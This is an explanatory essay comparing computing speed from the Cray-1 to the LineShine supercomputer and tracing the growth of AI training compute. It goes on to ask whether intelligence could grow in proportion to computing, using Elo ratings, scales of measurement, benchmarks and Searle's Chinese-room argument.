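Waiting for memory is a bigger problem today than it was on the Cray-1. The Cray-1 had 16 banks of memory, and each needed 50 nanoseconds, or four clock ticks, between accesses. In that time the processor could do at most eight additions and multiplications. Memory chips today take about as long to move from one row of data to another, but a single LineShine core can do nearly 10,000 operations in 50 nanoseconds. Processors avoid much of the waiting with caches, small, fast memories that hold recently used numbers, but these help only if the program uses the same numbers again soon.

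LINPACK uses each number many times. Solving *n* equations takes about 2*n*³/3 + 2*n*² operations on a table of *n*² coefficients, or roughly 2*n*/3 operations per coefficient. For 1,000 equations that is about 670, and the largest machines solve systems with millions of equations. A processor can therefore fetch a block of the table once and work on it for a long time.

HPCG allows far less reuse. Its equations describe a three-dimensional grid in which each point depends only on itself and its 26 nearest neighbours, so each equation has at most 27 nonzero coefficients. The program starts from a rough answer and improves it in repeated passes. In each pass over the table, it uses a coefficient for one multiplication and one addition and then has to fetch the next, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

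LineShine's 22 petaflop/s on HPCG is 1% of its LINPACK score. The figure is also about 1% for El Capitan, and 3.6% for Fugaku, which has unusually fast memory. LineShine is six years newer than Fugaku and five times as fast on LINPACK, but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG. Programs similar to HPCG have therefore gained much less from newer record machines than LINPACK scores suggest.

The Cray-1 has no HPCG score, but it could not have exceeded its peak of 160 megaflop/s, so LineShine is at least 137 million times as fast on this test. The Cray-1 would probably have scored far below its peak, because it could move only one number per clock tick from memory to its registers. If it had matched its Livermore average of 11.9 megaflop/s, LineShine would be 1.8 billion times as fast. The billionfold claim may therefore be about right for simulations that depend on memory, though this relies on a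 guess at the Cray-1's score.

### Phones, a Raspberry Pi and a graphics card

Longbottom is also the source of a popular comparison between the Cray-1 and the Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer that costs around $70 with its accessories. Slashdot's *How a Cray-1 Supercomputer Compares to a Raspberry Pi* repeated his remark that the Pi is more than 4.5 times as fast. That is true of the first model, from 2012, on the Livermore Loops benchmark. Later models are much faster, and the result depends on the benchmark. The table shows his single-core measurements in megaflop/s, with the gain over the Cray-1 in brackets.

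| Device | Livermore Loops, average | LINPACK, 100 equations | Whetstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 11.9 | 27 | 6 |
| Raspberry Pi 1 (2012) | 55 (4.6×) | 42 (1.6×) | 94 (16×) |
| Raspberry Pi 400 (2020) | 938 (79×) | 1,337 (50×) | 573 (96×) |
| Mid-priced phone (2021) | 1,468 (123×) | 1,986 (74×) | 905 (151×) |
| Laptop, Intel Core i5 (2021) | 4,273 (359×) | 9,088 (337×) | 1,353 (226×) |

Whetstone, a benchmark from 1972, does most of its arithmetic on single numbers, so the standard version made little use of the Cray-1's vector hardware. LINPACK suited that hardware much better. The first Pi had nearly nine times the Cray-1's clock speed but was only 60% faster on LINPACK. A 100 MHz Pentium from 1994 was the first PC in Longbottom's results to match the Cray-1 on the Livermore Loops, but it ran LINPACK at less than half the Cray-1's speed.

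The laptop reached 161 gigaflop/s at 64 bits when it used every core and ran a program that comes close to peak speed. Longbottom estimates that the Cray-1 would have reached 122 megaflop/s on the same calculation, so the laptop was about 1,300 times as fast.

Friedel gives much larger numbers for consumer hardware. About ten years ago, his friend John Nunn compared a $300 Nvidia graphics card, rated at 2,258 gigaflop/s, with a Cray-1 at 130 megaflop/s and found the card 17,000 times as powerful. But the card's rating is almost certainly a peak for 32-bit arithmetic, while the Cray-1 used 64-bit. Consumer graphics cards are often 24 or 32 times slower at 64 bits, so the gain at that precision was probably several hundredfold. Friedel also says that high-end smartphones now exceed one teraflop/s, or over 6,000 times the Cray-1's peak. That is plausible for a phone's graphics processor at low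 precision, but ordinary programs run mostly on the general-purpose cores, where Longbottom measured gains of 74 to 151 times on a cheaper and older phone.

### From speed to chess

Friedel published his article in July 2026, a month after LineShine took first place. Its main figure, over 13 billion times the speed of the Cray-1, is correct, and so is his claim that a year of the Cray-1's work would now take less than three milliseconds. But he wrongly describes computing nodes with graphics processors, which LineShine doesn't have, and a power draw of 20 megawatts, less than half of LineShine's. He also gives the Cray-1's electricity bill as $200,000 a month in modern terms, but that is the bill for a year, as a reader pointed out below the article.

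The article then moves from speed to ability. In 2017 Google's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules, and after nine hours of training it could beat the strongest existing programs. Friedel suggests that an exascale supercomputer could probably do the same and reach "a 4000 Elo level within minutes". (Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results. The best human players are rated a little above 2800.)

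This confuses training time with playing strength. A machine that ran AlphaZero's training 54 times faster would finish in ten minutes, but the resulting program would play no better than AlphaZero. Reaching a rating of 4000 might require longer training, a larger neural network or a deeper search during play. The speed of the hardware alone is not enough to work out how many rating points any of these would add, and Friedel offers no measurements of their effects.

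He doesn't believe that chess ability keeps rising with speed, either. Replying to a reader, he predicted that no engine on a supercomputer would ever exceed a rating of 4000, because of the nature of the game itself. If he is right, a machine a thousand times as fast as LineShine would not make an engine rated 4000 any stronger.

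## How much of the growth reached AI programs?

For about three decades, most AI programs ran on slow computers and so did not benefit from faster ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. Over the same period, the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

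### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Almost all the improvement went into making computers cheaper and more numerous. In the late 1950s the few AI centres used machines like the IBM 704, one of the largest of its day. In the 1960s they bought medium-sized computers for a few million dollars, and in the 1970s they worked mostly on the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. By the early 1980s a VAX provided 1 MIPS for $100,000. A Sun-3 workstation provided it for $10,000 a few years later, and a basic personal computer for $1,000 in 1990. The price had fallen several thousandfold, and more after adjusting for inflation.

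Moravec mainly blames small budgets, since even the pooled spending of several decades would not have bought AI researchers a serious supercomputer. He also blames habit and the belief of John McCarthy (a founder of the field) and his students that more power was unnecessary. After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

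The flat line at 1 MIPS is a simplification. IBM's 7090, a successor to the 704, performed only 229,000 additions per second, so the 704 must have been well below 1 MIPS. The computing power available to AI programs may therefore have grown by a factor of about ten over the period, still far less than 100,000.

Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Control Data and Cray let chess programs run on supercomputers they were testing before delivery to weapons laboratories. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second using 256 special-purpose chips. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rates Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess. That is 6,000 times his figure for other AI programs in 1998. Oil exploration and intelligence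 gathering also had large computers, but much of that work was secret.

Computing power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but most AI programs never received that increase. Because they stayed at the same speed, AI's slow progress in those years doesn't show whether faster machines would have helped them.

The fields where computing power did grow may be unrepresentative. In a comment on Moravec's essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought processor speed was the limit there. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. If they were right, there is no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to track growth in computing power.

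Hanson also asked about the Connection Machine, a computer that had thousands of small processors and was owned by some AI laboratories before 1990. Moravec replied that he had spent part of 1992 fitting a robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk, because the processors spent so much time passing data to each other. Other users had similar trouble, and the machines in AI laboratories were mostly idle.

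### The record of training compute

The amount of computation used to train a program depends on how long the computer runs as well as how fast it is. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated this amount, called training compute, for 123 milestone systems published since 1952. The table shows its results alongside OpenAI's 2018 estimate (the 2012–2018 row) and Epoch AI's latest rate (the last row).

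| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | 12× |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| 2015–2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Since 2020, frontier language models | – | 5.2 months | 5× (4× to 6×) |

The early-period figure of 21.3 months is rough. It is based on only 19 systems over 58 years, and its 95% interval runs from 17 to 29 months. Elsewhere in the paper, Sevilla and colleagues give 20 and 18 months instead.

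Even so, a doubling every 21.3 months means training compute grew about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, which seems to contradict Moravec. Longer running times can explain the difference. On the fitted trend, a milestone system needed about 700,000 FLOP in 1960 and about 80 billion in 1990. If each operation takes one instruction, a 1 MIPS computer could train the 1960 system in under a second and the 1990 system in just under a day. Few people could have a multi-million-dollar shared machine to themselves for a day, but anyone with a $1,000 computer could leave it running overnight. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over the holidays.

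Cheaper computers therefore probably helped programs that could take a long time to learn. They helped much less with programs that steered robots, because a robot needs answers immediately.

OpenAI's 2018 estimate made growth look much faster, partly because of AlphaGo, a family of Go-playing programs from Google's DeepMind. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much computing as the largest version, AlphaGo Zero, had used in 2017. Growth therefore looks very steep in a trend that ends with AlphaGo Zero and almost flat in one that starts there. One analyst concluded in 2021 that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues avoided the problem by treating large-scale models as a separate group, though they say they are not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI leaves the two largest AlphaGo systems out of its trend for frontier models because most of their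 computing went into simulating games to produce training data.

Since 1960, the amount of computation used to train AI systems has grown far more than the speed of the fastest computers. Training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, took roughly 20 orders of magnitude more computation than training a typical milestone system of 1960. The fastest computers sped up by about 12 orders of magnitude. Training grew more because it went from using one computer for seconds to using many thousands of chips for months. More than half of the 20 orders of magnitude came after 2010.

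### The closed models of 2026

Grok 4 dates from 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026. Developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 don't disclose their training compute, and there appears to be no published estimate of it. The closest is a reader's guess in the comments on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. The reader assumed 300 megawatts of AI chips capable of 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, running for three months at 40% of that speed. This comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is an estimate of the compute the companies could have used, not what they did use.

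A model's size alone doesn't determine how much computing power was used to train it, because that also depends on how much data the model processed. Size estimates are also uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, from how much factual knowledge a model has. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.6 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 5.1 trillion.

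When developers don't report how much computing they used to train a model, Epoch AI usually estimates it from their hardware or by counting the operations that training required. But for some older closed models, such as Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI infers the amount from benchmark scores, so those estimates can't serve as evidence that more computing produces better scores.

### Better chips, bigger budgets and longer runs

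Most of the recent growth in training compute came from spending more money. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise by 3.5 times a year, while the computing used rises by five times. A dollar therefore buys about 1.43 times as much each year, close to Epoch's separate figure of 1.49 for AI chips. Part of the extra cost comes from longer runs, since Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by 1.4 times a year since 2020. The other 2.5 times is higher spending per day of training:

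1.43 (efficiency) × 1.4 (length) × 2.5 (spending per day) ≈ 5.

On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added, efficiency accounts for about 22% of the growth, longer runs for 21% and higher daily spending for 57%. These shares are approximate because the rates cover slightly different periods and models. An older Epoch AI estimate, in *Data on AI Models*, was that costs grew by only 2.4 times a year. With that figure, longer runs and higher daily spending together would account for 54% of the growth instead of 78%.

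Epoch AI has also split the growth by physical cause, for frontier models since 2018. Each year, the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. More chips account for about 40% of the total growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Faster chips are not necessarily cheaper per operation, so their share does not measure hardware efficiency. The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because the data for each factor are missing for different models.

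Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, because after a certain point developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, though developers could offset this by using more chips.

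These figures cover only the run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final runs use a minority of companies' research and development computing. Much of the rest goes into testing which training methods work, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Total budgets are much larger. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

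### The cost of training Claude Opus on ENIAC

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of training a current frontier model on three generations of hardware: ENIAC, an American general-purpose electronic computer of 1946; the 2012 supercomputer Titan; and rented H100 chips. It assumes that training takes 10^26 FLOP.

| | ENIAC | Titan | H100 |
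|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 an hour |
| Working life | 9 years | 7 years | – |
| Power | 150 kW | 8,200 kW | Included in the rent |
| Electricity, per kWh | $0.02 | $0.06 | Included in the rent |
| Peak speed | 500 FLOP/s | 27 petaflop/s | 990 teraflop/s |
| Share of peak in use | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP, in 2026 dollars | 9 × 10^21 | 12 billion | 105 million |

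Running nonstop for nine years, ENIAC would have completed about 1.42 × 10^11 operations. Building and powering it for that long would have cost about $724,000, or $12.2 million in today's money, which is 0.0086 cents per operation. At that price, 10^26 operations would cost about $8.6 × 10^21, some 70 million times the world's yearly economic output. Completing them over the same nine years would take 700 trillion ENIACs, which would use about 600 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

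At 40% of its peak, one H100 does 1.43 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the job takes 70 million chip-hours at $1.50 each. About 96,000 chips could finish it in a month.

The figure of 10^26 FLOP is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published one for Opus. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported on his blog that Anthropic put its smaller Sonnet 3.7 below 10^26 FLOP and expected later models to be much bigger. A different total would change all three costs but not the ratios between them.

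MIT FutureTech gets one of those ratios wrong. It says that the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, but its own dollar figures give

(8.63 × 10^21) / (1.2 × 10^10) ≈ 7.19 × 10^11,

which is 719 billion. (Using the rounded ENIAC cost of 9 × 10^21 gives 750 billion.) From Titan to the rented H100s, the cost fell another 114-fold. The earlier fall was therefore about 6 billion times as large, where MIT FutureTech has 6 trillion.

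Most of that contrast comes from the difference in time spans. A 719-billion-fold fall over 66 years is an improvement of about 51% a year, and a 114-fold fall over 14 years is about 40% a year. Hardware efficiency gains have slowed somewhat, but MIT FutureTech's phrase for the last decade, "minimal efficiency gains", is too strong. The comparison also mixes precisions, since Titan's speed is for 64-bit numbers and the H100's is for 16-bit ones.

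The error also affects the article's comparison with investment. MIT FutureTech puts investment growth at 1.5 times a year until 2012 and 4.3 times a year since. Investment therefore grew about 420 billion-fold in the first period, so efficiency grew only 1.7 times as much as investment, not "almost 2,000x" as the article says.

But the rates of 1.5 and 4.3 match the growth Sevilla and colleagues found in training compute, which already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. If that is where the rates come from, the corrected numbers support MIT FutureTech's main argument better than its own comparison does. Before 2012, training compute and efficiency grew by similar amounts, so spending on a typical run hardly grew and better hardware accounts for essentially the whole increase. After 2012, training compute grew about 740 million-fold and efficiency only 114-fold, so spending per run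 rose 6.5-million-fold.

### Did early AI lack ideas or computing power?

MIT FutureTech concludes that AI had many of its essential ideas by the 1960s but lacked the hardware to use them. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to predict the next piece of an English text from the statistics of what came before, the task language models train on today. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing networks with many layers by 1962. In 1990 Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers were keeping neural networks small.

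The list has gaps, as MIT FutureTech admits. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network, came into general use only in the mid-1980s, although several people had found versions of it earlier. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. MIT FutureTech makes the plausible but hard-to-test argument that researchers with more computing power would have found the missing methods sooner, because impressive results would have shown which ideas were worth pursuing and drawn more people and money into the field.

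Data may have been just as scarce. Many early researchers thought their programs failed for lack of knowledge, and Moravec partly agrees. He thinks human intuition requires both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. In 1988 IBM's translation system Candide learned from the digitised proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were just large enough to train a model that predicts words from the few before them. MIT FutureTech argues that data depended on hardware too, since today's huge text collections exist because millions of people bought cheap computers and wrote on the internet. But a laboratory with a vastly faster computer in 1970 would still have had no internet text to train on.

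Hardware alone ruled out a model the size of Opus for decades. Moravec puts the supercomputers of 1990 at about a billion calculations per second, a thousand times the power available to a typical AI program. A larger budget could have given an AI program that much power. But even in a full year, one of those supercomputers would have done only about 3 × 10^16 operations, and Opus needs three billion times as many.

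By 2012 this was no longer true of somewhat smaller models. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the speed MIT FutureTech assumes, Titan could in principle have done that much work in about 17 months, at a cost of some $36 million in today's money. OpenAI did not release GPT-3 until 2020 because it also required the transformer, which did not exist until 2017, and someone willing to risk tens of millions of dollars on training a model to predict the next word.

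## What would it mean for intelligence to grow in proportion to computing power?

"A trillion times more intelligent" means nothing unless intelligence has a unit, as computing power does, and a zero to count from. No accepted measure of intelligence has both. Skill at a single task is easier to measure, and chess skill is among the easiest to measure, but even in chess the same results look like steady or explosive progress depending on the unit.

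### Scales of measurement

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) sorted scales into four types by how much one can change the numbers without spoiling the scale.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Harmless changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity | Swapping any label for another unused one | Footballers' shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
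| Interval | Order and equal differences | Changing the unit or moving the zero | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Changing the unit | Length |

"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, one with a true zero. Going from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number in Celsius, but the same temperatures are 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the warmer one is only 3.5% higher.

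Stevens thought that intelligence tests gave an ordinal scale that came close to an interval scale. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because people differ little compared with the amount they all have. That is reasonable for comparing people, but it doesn't help with a computer of 1960 and one of 2026, where the earlier machine may be very near zero. (Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use as a guide in designing statistical software, which is a separate matter from whether "twice as intelligent" makes sense.)

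IQ measures a person's rank within a population. Gregory Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that classical tests rank people by their total scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The top scorer among eight billion people would therefore have an IQ of about 195, however large the gap between that person and everyone else, and an IQ of 100 trillion would not describe anybody. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI warns that the index's absolute values are meaningless, though it considers differences between models comparable.

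Benchmark percentages have a true zero, but they count right answers rather than measure ability. Suppose one student gets 75% on a maths test and another gets 50%. The first has one and a half times as many right answers, half as many mistakes, and three times the odds of getting a question right. All three ratios are correct, but there is no clear reason to treat any one of them as the ratio of the students' mathematical ability. A percentage also can't rise past 100, so a program that scores 50% can at most double its score.

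The choice of questions also distorts benchmark scores. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems needed. Someone has to look at the problems to find out which.

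### The Elo formula

Chess avoids much of this trouble, because being good at a game is nearly the same thing as winning it. If two players have Elo ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Elo has no true zero, because adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A player rated 2800 would be expected to score about 3,200 times as many points as an opponent rated 1400.

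Rearranging the formula gives the odds, meaning the first player's expected points divided by the second's:

*E* / (1 − *E*) = 10^((*R*₁ − *R*₂)/400).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. Players can also be rated by giving each one a strength of 10^(*R*/400), where *R* is their Elo rating. The odds between any two players are then the ratio of their strengths. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Strength has a true zero, which would belong to a player who always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. Lewis accepts it as a real ratio scale of winning odds for these reasons.

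Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that chess programs gained about 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, across a hundred-million-fold increase in all. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a gain of 242 points multiplies them by 10^(242/400), or about four. Measured by these odds, chess strength grew more slowly than computing power *C*, roughly as *C*^0.6.

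The table applies that rate to a program playing against an earlier version of itself.

| Computing | Elo points gained | Odds against the earlier version | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 1 million | 1,452 | 4,300 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 100 million | 1,936 | 70,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

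All three columns contain the same information on different scales. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the Elo rating rises by the same amount, while the odds rise by more at each step. The expected score hardly changes after the first thousandfold increase.

Chess ability does not keep pace with computing in any of them. Doubling the computing improves the odds by only about 52%, and doubling the odds takes a little more than three times the computing. For the odds to grow in proportion to computing, each tenfold increase would have to add 400 Elo points instead of 242. If the trend held over a trillionfold increase, the gain would be about 2,900 points, or odds of 18 million to one.

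The choice of unit also affects how Thompson and colleagues' main conclusion applies to chess. They found that exponential growth in computing power produces only linear improvement, whereas economists usually assume a power law. But when chess performance is measured in odds of winning, the result is a power law with an exponent below 1, which economists call ordinary diminishing returns.

Odds of 70,000 to one have to be calculated, because the weaker program would be expected to score only a few points in hundreds of thousands of games. Ratings that far apart depend on a chain of opponents in between. If A beats B and B beats C, each at four to one, the model predicts that A will beat C at sixteen to one. Over eight such steps, even a small error in the assumption that odds multiply could change the final odds a great deal.

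### Is Elo the natural measure of chess skill?

In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. He showed on CITP Blog that the best programs' Elo ratings had climbed in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. If Elo is the natural measure of chess skill, as he claimed, then exponential growth in computing capacity and algorithm performance can still leave an AI system's ability growing only linearly.

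Some readers replied that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten responded four days later in CITP Blog's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that raising a fixed number to the power of each rating produces a scale, which he named ExpElo, that gives the same predictions and grows exponentially. Any measure that grows linearly can be converted this way, and taking logarithms turns exponential growth back into linear growth. He therefore thought the question was which scale best matches what people mean by skill. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

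The evenly spaced classes are weaker evidence than they look. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the federation was already using 200-point classes under a rougher rating system from 1950. Arpad Elo wanted a round number of points to stand for an expected score of about 75%, so he used the existing 200 points and doubled them to get the 400 in his formula. The classes are evenly spaced in Elo partly because he built the formula around them. They show that chess players found it convenient to talk about skill in equal steps, but they can't establish that the step from 1000 to 1200 involves as much skill as the step from 2600 to 2800.

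A reader, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that players can only be ranked, so any numerical rating is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess. He may have conceded too much. Match results also show how often each player wins, which a ranking leaves out, and the prediction that A will beat C at sixteen to one could turn out to be false. Games can therefore test some of what Elo's equal differences imply. But Elo and ExpElo make the same predictions, so no chess result could favour one over the other, which is a problem for Felten.

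Both scales also have a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten estimated how close a strong player might be to that ceiling, assuming the player makes a wrong move 1% of the time and a game lasts 50 moves. Such a player makes about one mistake every two games, so roughly half its games have none. Against a perfect opponent, it would draw those games and, at worst, lose the rest, scoring at least 25%. By the Elo formula, that puts it at most about 190 points below perfect play.

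Felten cited research by Ken Regan suggesting that perfect chess play would have a rating of around 3600, put AlphaZero at about 3500, and expected progress to level off within a few years. By July 2021 the best program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, according to Thompson and colleagues. That fits Felten's forecast, although ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable and the figure for perfect play is an estimate.

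One of Felten's readers, an International Master in correspondence chess, doubted that the programs were so close to perfection and proposed a more direct test. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, so researchers could give a program these positions without the stored solutions and count its mistakes. This would compare the program with perfect play instead of other programs.

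Near the ceiling, the measured gap between two programs starts to depend on the conditions of the match. Lewis points out that top chess engines keep drawing when they play from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start games from positions that already favour one side. An engine that looks clearly better under those conditions might show almost no advantage in ordinary chess.

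### Units tied to something people value

If nothing about chess determines which unit to use, it may be better to measure something people want, such as a cheaper or more valuable result.

The time a machine takes to produce a fixed result comes closest to supporting the popular inference that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. Alan Turing devised a chess algorithm around 1950 but had to work through it by hand, which took 15 to 30 minutes per move. According to Thompson and colleagues, a 2017 computer running the algorithm could choose each move in less than five milliseconds, at least 180,000 times as fast. Similarly, a machine a trillion times as fast as one from 1960 can do the older machine's work in a trillionth of the time, if the work can be divided among its processors. The gain in speed is proportional to the computing power, but Turing's algorithm still looks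 only two moves ahead and plays as badly as before.

Cost works as a measure only when the result stays the same. It can't compare a program that plays weak chess with one that plays strong chess, except through an estimate of what matching each one would cost. It also gives no ratio for a result that nobody could previously obtain at any price.

Error rates seem more promising for tasks such as recognising faces, and Felten regarded them as a natural measure there. On Freedom to Tinker (2018), he worked out what a falling error rate is worth. If a right answer is worth *R*, a wrong one *W*, and the error rate is *e*, the average value of a decision is

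*R* − *e* × (*R* − *W*).

Suppose a right answer is worth a dollar and a wrong one nothing, and people make mistakes 5% of the time. A machine's error rate starts at 40% and halves every year. For the first three years the machine is no better than a person, so people keep making the decisions, and each is worth 95 cents on average. In the fourth year the machine's error rate drops to 2.5%, and the average value rises to 97.5 cents. A perfect machine would add only another 2.5 cents. The error rate falls exponentially, but the value stays flat for three years, makes half of its total possible gain in the fourth, and grows by less each year after that.

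Felten admitted that the model was too simple, because better answers may make other tasks possible and people may want more of them. The model also leaves out the price of each decision. A machine that makes more mistakes than a person can still be worth using if it costs a thousandth as much, so its value may begin to rise well before it is as accurate as a person.

An AI system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, has a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis doubts that it is proportional to capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half the time at 293 minutes, and the length for Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to these figures, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially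 with its difficulty, in which case an exponentially growing horizon may reflect steady gains in ability.

How many hours a task takes also depends on who does it. On tasks that came from maintaining its own code, METR found that its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to do the tasks for timing. Still, someone deciding how much work to hand over to a machine may reasonably care more about hours than about ability.

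Money is a ratio scale too, and Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI's progress. But the amount buyers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, not necessarily how large it is. A small gain in ability can be worth a lot. The best footballers do not run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals, but they can earn many times as much, partly because the winners of a tournament take most of the rewards. A large gain may also be worth little if no one has found a use for it. METR's studies of software engineers in 2025 and 2026 found that AI changed their productivity by between about −20% and +20%, over a period when time horizons grew from about one hour to five.

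No single unit of measurement is the correct one, even among those tied to something of value. Growth can be proportional when measured by the cost of a calculation but not when measured by its quality, so anyone who claims proportional growth has to say which measure they mean.

### Does intelligence have a single dimension?

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the search for a unit of intelligence is misguided. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking that vary separately. If it were one quantity, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but he knows of no evidence for such a ranking. Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which people can't do, and a calculator is already better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that future machines will differ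 from people in many ways, and that calling them "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

A single score such as IQ or the ECI can summarise many results fairly well within a group of similar minds. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Lewis notes that AI models show much the same pattern across benchmarks. But the dimension that fits people is not quite the same as the one that fits AI models, and he expects that giving IQ tests to models, or AI benchmarks to people, would produce a much weaker pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places people and models on one scale but calls this "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Its alternative version has four dimensions of skill.

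Kelly also says there is no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence, however one measures it, and that only the resources going into AI grow exponentially. This fits badly with his first claim, that intelligence has no single dimension. If it has none, saying that it isn't growing exponentially is as hard to interpret as saying that it is. Some measures do grow exponentially, including winning odds in chess and, in recent years, time horizons. His argument works better against people who say intelligence is growing exponentially without naming a measure.

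When Kelly asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth in machine intelligence, Kurzweil replied that intelligence has a hierarchy of levels, and that adding each level takes an exponential improvement in computing and in the complexity of algorithms. Exponential progress in both therefore adds levels at a steady rate. This is a log-linear relation, close to what Felten saw in chess. Kurzweil still expected machines to become comparable to people by 2029, so a belief in rapid progress does not require intelligence to grow in proportion to computing.

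### More computation and understanding

In a 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil predicted about computing power and what machines would do with it. But he denied that any of this would bring a machine closer to having a mind.

Searle's argument uses a man locked in a room who does not know how to play chess. People outside pass him symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He looks them up in a rule book and passes back other symbols. If the rules are good enough, he wins his games, but he understands nothing about chess. Searle says a computer running a chess program does the same thing, so it doesn't understand chess either. A faster computer only goes through the rule book faster. He compares a simulated brain to a simulated stomach,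 which can be perfect and still not digest a pizza.

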